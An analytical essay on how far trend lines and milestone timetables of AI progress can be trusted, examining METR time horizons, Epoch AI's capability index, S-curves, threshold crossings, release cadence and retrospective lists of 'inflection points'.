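# Does AI progress follow a steady schedule of milestones, and how far can its trend lines be trusted?

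## The claim of a steady schedule and the measures used to test it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often take the form of a timetable. AI systems first wrote short passages of working code, then completed software jobs that take a skilled person hours. Because such steps seemed to come at a fairly regular pace, forecasters extend the sequence to predict when the next one will come. They usually support the timetable with a chart on which the results of successive AI models fall close to a straight line.

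People often conflate three claims about AI progress. The cadence claim is that threshold events come at roughly equal intervals, where a threshold event is the first time an AI system passes a stated level of ability. The rate claim is that some measure of ability grows at a constant pace. The runway claim is that one can tell from the curve how much time remains before progress levels off or before a named capability arrives. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

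### What researchers measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, and the frontier at a given date is the best result any released model has achieved by then. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, their scores bunch together near the top and no longer separate the best model from the next best. Researchers call this saturation. A single benchmark therefore covers only a short stretch of progress, and a trend line spanning several years requires a measure that remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate.

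Two such measures recur in the disputes. One is the time horizon, estimated by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another rate is given). A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measure does not count how long the model itself runs. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* recounts that this narrowness drew heavy criticism when the first results appeared.

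The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. It used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Because some models have taken both older and newer tests, the scale continues to work after any one test saturates. Its numbers are a convention, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

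Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in every period, and exponential when it multiplies by the same factor in every period and so has a fixed doubling time. Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps upward represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100), so exponential growth appears as a straight line. An S-curve, or logistic curve, begins almost exactly like an exponential, then levels off at a ceiling. Its inflection point, the date when it stops steepening, comes at half the ceiling.

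| Period | Linear: adds 10 each period | Exponential: doubles each period | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 121 | 4,096 | 804 |

At period 6 the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 6%, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By period 10 the exponential is twice as high. The early rows don't show the height of the ceiling either, since an S-curve that levels off at 10,000 would also be at about 64 in period 6. Constance Crozier points out in *Forecasting s-curves is hard* that an S-curve has only three parameters, so three exact observations should determine it. But real observations scatter around the curve, and a little scatter early on changes the estimated ceiling a great deal.

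A close in-sample fit, meaning a close match between a curve and the data used to fit it, is therefore weak evidence. At period 6, both curves would fit almost perfectly. An out-of-sample test compares a fitted curve with results that weren't used to fit it. Here, that would mean drawing both curves at period 6 and checking which one matches the new result at period 10.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that slopes and turning points on a chart of benchmark scores mean little unless the scores have natural units, and that most have none. Going from 40% to 50% on a test may take far more progress than going from 50% to 60%, or far less. The time horizon is measured in minutes of human work, which are a natural unit of time, though not obviously of ability, while ECI points are not natural units of anything. A rate of progress is therefore constant only on a particular measure.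 For the same models, ECI can rise linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose the rate claim holds perfectly and the time horizon doubles every six months. If the threshold events are tasks of one hour, one working day (8 hours), one working week (40 hours) and one working month (167 hours), the waits between them are about 18, 14 and 12 months, which looks like acceleration. The next wait, to a working year of 2,000 hours, is about 21 months, which looks like a slump. The waits differ only because each threshold is a different multiple of the one before it.

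Milestones can also arrive regularly when the rate of progress is irregular. If test designers release a harder benchmark every year, set at a level that next year's models will just about master, then models will master one benchmark per year whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Even a perfect record of growth does not show how long the growth will last. A quantity may double on schedule for six years and stop in the seventh because some input ran out, with no sign of this in the earlier data. Conversely, a forecaster can sometimes predict when a process will end even if it has no steady rate or evenly spaced landmarks. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of an epidemic, where someone who knows how quickly the infection spreads, how likely a cure is and how many people are susceptible can work out roughly when cases will level off, though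 the growth rate changes throughout.

Dating a milestone also requires placing it on the trend's axis. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends METR's recent trend and forecasts that, if it holds, by the end of 2027 AI systems will be able to do one month of software work that needs little background knowledge. This forecast is clear because a month of work is itself a time horizon. "An AI that can replace a research team" has no position on the axis without a separate argument for one, which the trend line can't provide.

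### The case for trusting trend lines

Joel Becker, who works at METR, argues in *Straight lines on graphs* that progress in AI has been "remarkably regular". He says most people who now believe this were suspicious at first, but the trend line proved more accurate than their own implicit guesses about what would come next. He doubts that a blog post can pass on this intuition. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which attacked straight-line arguments, shows one such change of mind. Its writer added a note in 2026 saying, "It looks like I was wrong!" In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared commentators who saw AI stalling to people who treated Covid-19 as a remote possibility long after the early growth in cases had made its course clear.

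Becker also uses a working assumption that he does not believe literally, that AI is much better in some domains than in others but improves at a similar rate in all of them. Models would then become good at the skills they are poor at today, but later than at other skills. He writes that with about 20 effective data points, nobody can reliably tell a real change in METR's trend from noise. He adds that the tasks METR measures have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train their models, so the trend may describe an increasingly narrow range of abilities, and that slower growth in computing power could delay later milestones.

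Testimony from converts is a poor substitute for a scored record, since people remember the line that beat them and forget the lines that bent. A scored record does exist outside AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the costs of 53 technologies, put themselves at successive dates in the past, extended the recent trend and compared the result with what happened next, up to 20 years on. Their basic model concerns the logarithm of cost, *y*:

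*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Each year's value is last year's plus a steady drift *μ* and a random shock *n*, whose effect is permanent. A forecaster who estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead should expect an error with variance *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), where *K* is the typical size of one year's shock. The *τ* term comes from future shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds up with each year of the forecast. With five past changes, the typical error is about 3*K* at five years ahead, 5.5*K* at ten and 10*K* at twenty.

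Actual errors were larger than this because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, their formula described the observed errors well. Some of the 53 trends broke, and the measured errors include those breaks. The forecasts used no information about why any particular cost fell. These results support projecting a trend line with error bars that widen quickly, but not predicting a specific date.

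Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, a plausible cause of falling costs because producers learn from experience. In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is little evidence in favor of trend lines over forecasts based on causes, because the two methods give nearly the same forecasts when production grows exponentially.

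Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked older cost forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. Models that used only time or the amount deployed came closer than experts did. Every method, including the trend lines, underestimated progress in almost every technology. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, likewise report that reviews of past expert forecasts found many of them inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

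So extrapolation has a respectable record against expert opinion. It has hardly been compared with well-tested causal models, and Farmer and Lafond expect causal theories to give better forecasts eventually. All of these tests also concern costs in money, where the units are not in dispute. Applying the result to ECI points or time horizons is an analogy, which I think is reasonable only if the AI measures pass out-of-sample tests of their own.

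Alexander adds examples of forecasters predicting plateaus too soon. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected solar installation to level off, but it kept growing. He grants that every exponential ends, but says this doesn't tell us when. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's rule, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, a trend of age *t* has a chance of *t*/(*t* + *x*) of surviving another *x* years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of fewer than two. The result depends heavily on the starting date, and counting from the rise of deep learning in 2012 raises the median to 14 years.

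### Why a trend needs its causes

One objection is that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. A commenter in the May 2026 discussion of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that anyone told that a trend will continue, but not what drives it, is "being told a wizard did it". The commenter's best example is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's present output, while the world economy has long grown by 3% or 4% a year. The two trends cannot both continue, and neither chart shows which one will end.

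Someone replies in the same discussion that Lindy's rule would extend a three-year trend only to about 2028, which avoids the absurdity. The commenter answers that a driver who has covered 100 metres and sees a wall 10 metres ahead does not expect to cover another 100. The two camps are closer than they sound, because Alexander also puts understanding the process first and uses Lindy's rule only when that understanding is missing. They disagree about whether anyone can see a limit that would stop the trend.

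The airspeed record, another of Alexander's examples, shows how hard that is. Jets replaced propellers when propellers reached their limits, so an engineer who correctly predicted those limits would still have been wrong to predict that the record would stop rising. Jets then took the record to about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed because nobody had enough reason to pay for a replacement. A causal account has to cover both what drives a trend and what is likely to replace that driver if it fails.

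Such accounts are incomplete for AI. Forecasters know fairly well what data centres cost and how fast companies can build them, but they know much less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why larger models keep improving at all. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes one possible obstacle. Progress would slow if models came to need scientific experiments or action in the physical world to improve. METR's data showed no such slowing when the essay appeared in November 2025.

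A forecaster can distrust trend lines and still expect a lot from AI. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence, but rejects it for tasks they cannot yet do at all. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. A forecaster who extended the abilities in that table would have missed most of what mattered by 2025. For tasks AI cannot yet do, Erdil reasons from the computing power and training data that a human brain needs, and the resulting estimates span many orders of magnitude.

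## How a smooth trend produces sudden milestones, and how regular they are

A milestone can arrive suddenly even though the ability behind it has grown at the same pace all along.

### From a steady slope to a sudden pass

Suppose ability *x* rises at a constant rate:

*x*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the gain per year. A system reaches a threshold *θ* when *a* + *bt* = *θ*, which happens at time (*θ* − *a*)/*b*. The wait between two thresholds a distance *D* apart is therefore *D*/*b*, whatever the starting level. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, thresholds 5 points apart come every four months and thresholds 10 points apart every eight.

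How often milestones arrive therefore depends on *D* as much as on *b*, and whoever draws up the list chooses *D*.

The suddenness comes from how benchmarks turn ability into a score. A common model, which Epoch AI also uses to build the ECI, is a logistic curve:

*s* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *d*)))

The score *s* runs from 0 to 1, *d* is the level of ability that earns 50%, and *k* sets how steeply the score climbs around that level. The score is 10% when *k*(*x* − *d*) is −2.197 and 90% when it is +2.197, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/*k* points of ability, or 4.39/(*kb*) years.

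With *b* = 15, the climb takes about 18 months if *k* = 0.2 and about 9 months if *k* = 0.4, though these values of *k* are only illustrative. A test has a high *k* when its questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them. Mixing easy and very hard questions lowers *k*.

| Months from the midpoint | Ability relative to *d*, in ECI points | Score if *k* = 0.2 | Score if *k* = 0.4 |
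|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −15 | 5% | 0.2% |
| −6 | −7.5 | 18% | 5% |
| −3 | −3.75 | 32% | 18% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +3 | +3.75 | 68% | 82% |
| +6 | +7.5 | 82% | 95% |
| +12 | +15 | 95% | 99.8% |

Someone who checks the steeper test six months before the midpoint and again six months after it sees the score rise from 5% to 95%. A year before the first check, the score was close to zero. Ability rose by 15 points in each of those two years, but the score barely rose in the first.

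Long tasks have a similar effect. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. Judged by finished jobs, the system has gone from nearly useless to fairly useful, though its accuracy per step has risen by only four percentage points. Real systems can often notice and repair their mistakes, which weakens the effect.

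Releases also make progress look more sudden, because outsiders see the frontier move only when a company releases a model. If a laboratory's systems pass a threshold in March, outsiders may not see it until a launch in May. A single release can pass several thresholds at once. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the ECI record from 130 to about 136.6 in one day in September 2024, which would have passed three thresholds on a list spaced two points apart.

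### How regular the ECI records have been

The formula predicts evenly spaced crossings if progress is steady and the thresholds are equally far apart. Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates allows a test of this. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, the longest lead of any model. OpenAI's o1 had the second longest, at 98 days, and the median for the 17 leaders after GPT-4, up to June 2026, was about seven weeks. These leads are a poor guide to progress because any increase, however small, counts as a new record. Some records beat the previous one by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Fixed thresholds partly avoid this problem, since a tiny improvement crosses one only if the previous record was just below it.

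Between June 2024 and September 2026, AI models passed eight thresholds spaced five points apart, from 130 to 165. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 on 20 June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 135 in September 2024, o1 reached 140 in December, o3 reached 145 in April 2025 and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. In the table that runs to June 2026, the first models above 155 came out on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 on 23 April. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 165 at the start of September, with a score of about 167.

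The starting point of 130 is arbitrary, so a second set of thresholds, from 128 to 163, serves as a check. A later edition of the scores, which Epoch AI drew from its data on 1 September 2026, serves as another. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, and the leading models' scores changed by up to about 1.5 points between the two editions.

| Thresholds | Edition of the scores | Days between crossings | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
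|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 135 … 165 | June 2026 | 84, 96, 120, 113, 182, 77, 131 | 115 | 35 | 0.31 |
| 130, 135 … 165 | September 2026 | 84, 96, 120, 113, 126, 133, 131 | 115 | 18 | 0.16 |
| 128, 133 … 163 | June 2026 | 122, 96, 98, 77, 161, 156, 131 | 120 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 128, 133 … 163 | September 2026 | 122, 96, 104, 129, 103, 107, 180 | 120 | 29 | 0.24 |

(The last gap in each row dates Astra from 1 September 2026. OpenAI began its rollout two days later, which would add two days.)

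The last column measures how uneven the gaps are. Equal gaps would score 0. Random events, which are equally likely at any moment regardless of when the last one happened, would score about 1 over a long run. By this measure, the crossings are far from random. Seven random gaps would be as even as those in the first row only about 0.2% of the time, and as even as those in the third row about 0.1%.

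That comparison slightly understates how even the gaps could be by chance, because a five-point gain usually takes about two record-setting releases, and the total of two random waits varies proportionally less than a single wait. If each gap consisted of two random waits, the chance of gaps as even as those in the first row would rise to about 2%.

The gaps are not perfectly regular either, since the longest in the first row is more than twice the shortest. But even steady progress would produce uneven gaps, because outsiders see it only at releases. There were about 13 new records in the 803 days between the first and last crossings, or one every two months, so if ability rose perfectly steadily, each crossing would still go unseen for up to about two months. Those delays alone would scatter the gaps by about 25 days, and the scatters in the table range from 18 to 35 days. The records are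 therefore roughly consistent with steady progress, but also with moderately uneven progress.

Small changes in the scores can change the gaps considerably. The first row has a 182-day gap because GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 154.72 in the earlier edition, just short of 155. In the later edition it scores 155.07, so the crossing comes eight weeks earlier and the gap shrinks to 126 days. The 180-day gap in the last row also depends on half a point. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A score of 163 would have split that gap into waits of 96 and 84 days.

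The choice of thresholds can also create an apparent slowdown. In the second row, the gaps lengthen almost without interruption, from 84 days to more than 130. When the thresholds are moved down by two points, the steady lengthening disappears and only the last gap still looks long.

The choice of dates is another weakness, and I think a more serious one. The crossings above use release dates, but Epoch AI's table also records when companies announced their models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. By announcement date, the crossings of 140 and 145 are 15 days apart, and the next comes 230 days later. The measure of unevenness for the first row doubles to 0.63, and randomly timed crossings would be at least as even up to about one time in six. OpenAI may have changed o3 before releasing it, so the December version may not have scored as high. Even so,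 much of the apparent regularity comes from when companies choose to release their models.

Seven gaps are enough to make memoryless arrivals unlikely, if release dates are the right dates to use, but too few to detect a modest change of pace. If progress had sped up by a quarter after the fourth gap, the later gaps would be about 23 days shorter on average. The standard error of that comparison is about 27 days, so the change would have been indistinguishable from chance. The record is fairly long, at 803 days, but the two sets of thresholds use the same releases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

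The gaps in the first row give a 95% range of roughly three weeks to seven months for the wait until the next five-point threshold. Fitting a line to the scores can give a better forecast, because it uses the size of every step as well as the dates. Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models released between September 2024 and June 2026. (Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.) The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 165.3 on 3 September 2026, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score of about 167 falls within that range.

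This is an out-of-sample success, but an easy one, because the range covers more than seven months of progress at the fitted rate. The website Globaia may already provide a harder test, since it puts the frontier at 174, above the range that Epoch AI's line gives for early October. But Globaia's page has no clear date, and it gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in March 2023, while Epoch AI's own tables give about 126. The 174 figure is a reason to check whether 167 is still the record, but it isn't reliable enough to add to the series.

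### Version numbers and release dates

Before there was an index, people often judged the pace of progress by OpenAI's version numbers. GPT-2 came 248 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 came 469 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 1,020 days after GPT-3. Each wait was roughly twice the one before. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4. Another doubling would have made the wait about 2,040 days and put the release in the autumn of 2028.

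The forecast rested on only two ratios, 1.9 and 2.2, and it missed by three years. It also assumed that a new version number always stands for the same amount of progress. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. It estimates that GPT-5 took only about three times as much as GPT-4, though it labels that figure speculative. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about 18 times as much as GPT-4. Someone who defined the next generation by training computation could reasonably say that GPT-5 was not the model the forecast was about.

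Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which gives some support to counting GPT-5 as a new generation. Each step was measured on the benchmarks that mattered at the time, and these differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the two steps were equal. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI also released o1 and o3, each of which set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore reached users in models that a count of GPT version numbers leaves out.

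Release frequency has the opposite problem, since it makes progress look faster than it is. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a post in a personal newsletter, counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. A naive extrapolation gives a new flagship every day by about 2029.

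Segreto himself calls this extrapolation a trap, because much of the decline comes from more companies releasing models. If *N* companies each release a model every *g* days, the industry releases one every *g*/*N* days. Two companies on an 80-day schedule produce a model every 40 days between them, and eight produce one every 10, even though no company has sped up and models aren't improving any faster. Counting more companies also shortens the gaps, as Segreto found when he added Alibaba, Mistral and two others.

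New entrants explain only part of the speed-up, because some companies also began releasing models more often. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days to 29, and OpenAI's from 103 to 35. These roughly fourfold and threefold declines are about as large as the whole industry's over the same years. Google's gap widened in 2026. Segreto suggests that part of the speed-up within companies came from a one-off switch from saving improvements for an annual flagship to shipping smaller updates.

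His count depends on his own judgement of what counts as a flagship. It also contains at least one error, though this doesn't change the broad pattern. He gives the 1,020-day wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 29 months, but it was nearly 34.

More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress. If a company's models improve by *b* points a year and it releases *r* models a year, the average step is *b*/*r* points. Doubling the number of releases halves the average step without changing the yearly gain. At 15 points a year, the median ECI lead of seven weeks corresponds to a step of about two points. This is smaller than the uncertainty in most leading models' scores, which helps explain why it is so often unclear whether a new model has taken the lead.

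### Steady on which scale?

All of this assumes that an ECI point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, but the index has no natural unit. Stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others would still rank the models in the same order.

Suppose the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, it doubles every four months. The climb from 130 to 165 takes seven equal steps of five points, and each step doubles the time horizon, so a horizon that starts at one hour ends at 128 hours.

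Whether milestones come at regular intervals also depends on the scale, and nothing about the models determines which scale is right. On the ECI, thresholds five points apart come every four months. Thresholds of 8, 16, 24 and 32 hours of working time are also equally spaced, but the waits between them are 4 months, 2.3 months and 1.7 months.

Equal steps on the ECI are equal in one sense. In the logistic model above, each point adds the same amount, *k*, to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, wherever on the curve a model starts. With *k* = 0.2, a gain of five points multiplies those odds by about 2.7, which raises a score of 50% to 73%. This holds only if every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, differing just in difficulty and steepness. Other curves can fit similar scores and would space the models differently. Even if the shape is right, a fixed gain in the odds of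 answering test questions correctly may not be a fixed gain in anything people want from AI.

The objection defeats claims that progress is steady or speeding up if they don't name a scale, but it doesn't affect claims about dates. GPT-5 overtook o3 in August 2025 on any scale that preserves the models' ranking, and a forecast that some system will finish a week-long task by a given date is right or wrong regardless of the scale.

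It also weakens the argument that a trend deserves trust because it is straight. The past values of any series that only rises form a perfectly straight line on some scale. Straightness is informative only if the forecaster chose the scale before seeing the data, or if later results stay on the line. If the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, a straight line in ECI and an exponential in the time horizon are the same forecast. Agreement between them adds little unless the two measures draw on different evidence.

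### How rare large jumps are

So far, the underlying ability has improved smoothly, and only the milestones have appeared suddenly. Ability itself could also jump, and no trend line would predict the jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines how often such jumps have happened in other technologies. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI with roughly the general abilities of a person.

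AI Impacts, a research group, calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes a measure of progress well above what people would have expected from past progress. It measures the jump by how many years earlier progress would have taken to produce the same gain. Computer chess had a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people cared about. AI Impacts had not finished its investigation, but it had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases.

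The count leaves out first appearances. When someone builds the first scooter of a new model, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this definition but uninteresting. Counting in years avoids some of the trouble with scales, but the expected value still comes from extending a line, and AI Impacts used judgement to choose the line.

We can apply the same method to the ECI. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the best non-reasoning models, and it rises by about 6 points a year. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, that line stood at about 134.3 and o1 scored 142.7, a jump worth about 1.3 years of progress at the older rate. The shift to reasoning models was probably the most important change of method in these years, but the jump it produced was well short of ten years and smaller than the one in computer chess. Growth was also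 faster afterwards, which a measure of single jumps does not capture.

Large jumps are rare in other technologies, but AGI might be an exception. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that it would be and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

One argument for sudden jumps in AI ability draws on human evolution. People are far more successful than other apes despite separating from them recently in evolutionary terms, so a small change in design may bring a huge gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things people now excel at, such as science. AI developers do aim at such abilities, so they would probably build somewhat worse versions first. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains. The argument would be stronger if individual people turned out to be radically better than apes at abilities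 that evolution had been selecting for.

Another argument for expecting a sudden jump is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea, so that whoever finds it leaps ahead. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. Reasoning models are slight evidence for the argument, because training a model to think for longer is a fairly simple idea to state, and it brought a jump of about a year's worth of progress.

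The best-known argument is that AI will speed up AI research, with each improvement making the next one quicker. This would make growth accelerate very fast rather than cause a break in the curve, but people living through it might not notice the difference. AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world around them. To change its view, it would want a specific reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or quantitative models that show it. I find this reply weaker than the others because the rarity of runaway loops in general is weak evidence about one whose strength researchers could measure directly.

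Another suggested cause of a sudden jump is that once one AGI exists, its owner can run a great many copies. AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused, because the same is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer overnight, but it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can magnify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

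The argument from uneven skills comes closest to the threshold mechanism. A job requires a minimum level of each of many skills, and an AI system can replace the worker only when its weakest relevant skill reaches that minimum. By then most of its other skills are far above what the job needs. Self-driving cars, for instance, might already be much better than people at noticing cyclists by the time they are good enough to go everywhere, so cyclists' safety would improve abruptly when the cars came into use.

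This explanation doesn't require any single skill to improve suddenly. AI Impacts objects that the same thing should then happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and that such replacements are common while large jumps are rare. It adds that people can usually use new technology alongside human workers, so the gains start before full replacement. How abrupt the change is therefore depends on how useful a system is while it still lacks one of the skills the job needs.

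## How the choice of milestones shapes the pattern

The ECI thresholds in the previous section are spaced evenly, one every five points. Most AI timelines are made by someone who looks back over the releases and picks the ones they think mattered, so the spacing between milestones depends on that person's judgement as well as on the technology.

### Turning points named afterwards

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models publicly on his blog, lists three turning points for large language models (LLMs) up to November 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made coding agents, which let a model edit files and run code by itself, reliable enough for his daily work. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 began solving problems by brute force whenever he could define a goal and supply the right tools. In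 September and October, several models became very good at 3D modelling, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the first he had used that seemed to understand what makes a game fun.

Willison uses "inflection point" loosely to mean a noticeable change in what he can get done, rather than a point on an S-curve. His standard also changes from entry to entry. He counts coding agents because they became reliable, Fable 5 because it needed less help, and the autumn models because they became good at a new kind of work. Nobody can say how much ability improved between these events, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from the time between them.

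The turning point of November 2025 was hard to see at the time. When GPT-5.1 came out, Willison gave it his usual test, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and wrote that the results "feel like a regression" from GPT-5 (Willison, 2026). He titled his launch-day post on Opus 4.5 *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025). By 4 January 2026, he was calling the same weeks an inflection point (Willison, 2026). In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, he attributes the delay to many programmers having time to experiment only over the December holidays, when they realized how much had changed (Willison, 2026).

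Willison's January note credits "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November", but GPT-5.2 came out in December, and his later posts name GPT-5.1 instead. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes a sentence from the January note and also gives GPT-5.2 as a November release. The shared mistake suggests that Fowler took at least part of his account from Willison, so their agreement on the month is weaker evidence than it seems. Fowler does add, from his own experience, that he wrote his last code by hand sometime in late 2025, without realising at the time that it was the last.

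Other programmers describe a similar change but date and explain it differently. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, places it "specifically this last December". Lawson (2026) writes in *AI tribalism* that within a year he went from calling LLMs amusing toys to having Claude Code write about 90% of his code. He is sure that "some threshold was reached" in 2025, but doesn't know whether to credit Opus 4.5, a training method or the design of Claude Code.

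So many similar reports, some from former sceptics, are decent evidence that coding agents became much more useful to experienced programmers that winter, but weaker evidence of exactly when. People who tried the tools in December and noticed nothing new had little reason to write about it, and Willison refers to a "genre" of posts saying that agents got good in November.

None of this requires a jump in ability. Willison calls the November models incremental improvements and says that a model occasionally "crosses an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working", which is the threshold mechanism described in the previous section. The ECI record did cross a threshold that month, at 153 points in the second set used above, but it did so on 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a model Willison's list doesn't credit. In *The last six months in LLMs in five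 minutes*, Willison (2026) recalls that the title of supposedly best model changed hands five times around then, so several releases could be chosen to mark the change.

A retrospective list can also leave out an earlier inflection point. In late May 2026, Willison called April 2026 "a new inflection point" because companies had begun paying AI laboratories large sums for coding agents. The site bubbles.town reposted the passage, and the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it reported the argument at length in *OpenAI e Anthropic potrebbero aver trovato il vero business dell'AI*. The November list omits April. That is consistent if the list covers only abilities, since April was about revenue, but readers counting Willison's inflection points will get different totals from different posts. He also hasn't decided whether to add Claude Fable 5.2, which would be a fourth entry, less than two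 months after Opus 5.5.

The "DeepSeek Moment" of January 2025 is a milestone that later looked less important. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model, its app went to the top of the App Store, share prices fell and commentators announced that China had caught up. In *2025 Year in Review*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the reaction was overblown and that DeepSeek was still about eight months behind the leading American companies. Someone listing milestones that January would probably have included DeepSeek's release, and could easily have missed Opus 4.5 when updating the list in November 2025.

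Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI, has named four leaps over a longer period. According to gentic.news' *The Four Quantum Leaps* (2026), they are ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4 in spring 2023, reasoning models in spring 2025 and workable agents in December 2025. The article is a poor source because it is AI-generated and dates Mollick's original post to May 2025, seven months before the last leap on the list. If it reports the leaps correctly, they are far from evenly spaced.

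| List | Dates used | Months between events |
|---|---|---|
| Willison, November 2026 | Nov 2025, Jun 2026, Sep 2026 | 7, 3 |
| The same, with his April 2026 entry restored | Nov 2025, Apr 2026, Jun 2026, Sep 2026 | 5, 2, 3 |
| Mollick, as gentic.news reports it | Nov 2022, Mar 2023, Apr 2025, Dec 2025 | 4, 25, 8 |
| The same, dating reasoning models from their first preview | Nov 2022, Mar 2023, Sep 2024, Dec 2025 | 4, 18, 15 |

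The last row is as defensible as the one above it because, according to the article, the third leap began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and reached its full form with o3 the following spring. Changing that one date replaces a sharp speed-up after 2025 with two waits of similar length.

The two lists overlap for only a few months, and they agree there. Mollick's ends with agents in December 2025, and Willison's begins with agents a month earlier. Willison leaves out reasoning models because they fall before his twelve months. But his review of the previous year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), opens with them, so he and Mollick seem to agree on this point too.

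According to the newsletter issue *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Karpathy called Fable 5 a step change as large as the one the previous November. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* described it as only "a bit above-trend on the graphs". Both views could be right, because a model can be close to the trend and still be the first to finish a kind of job that its user cares about.

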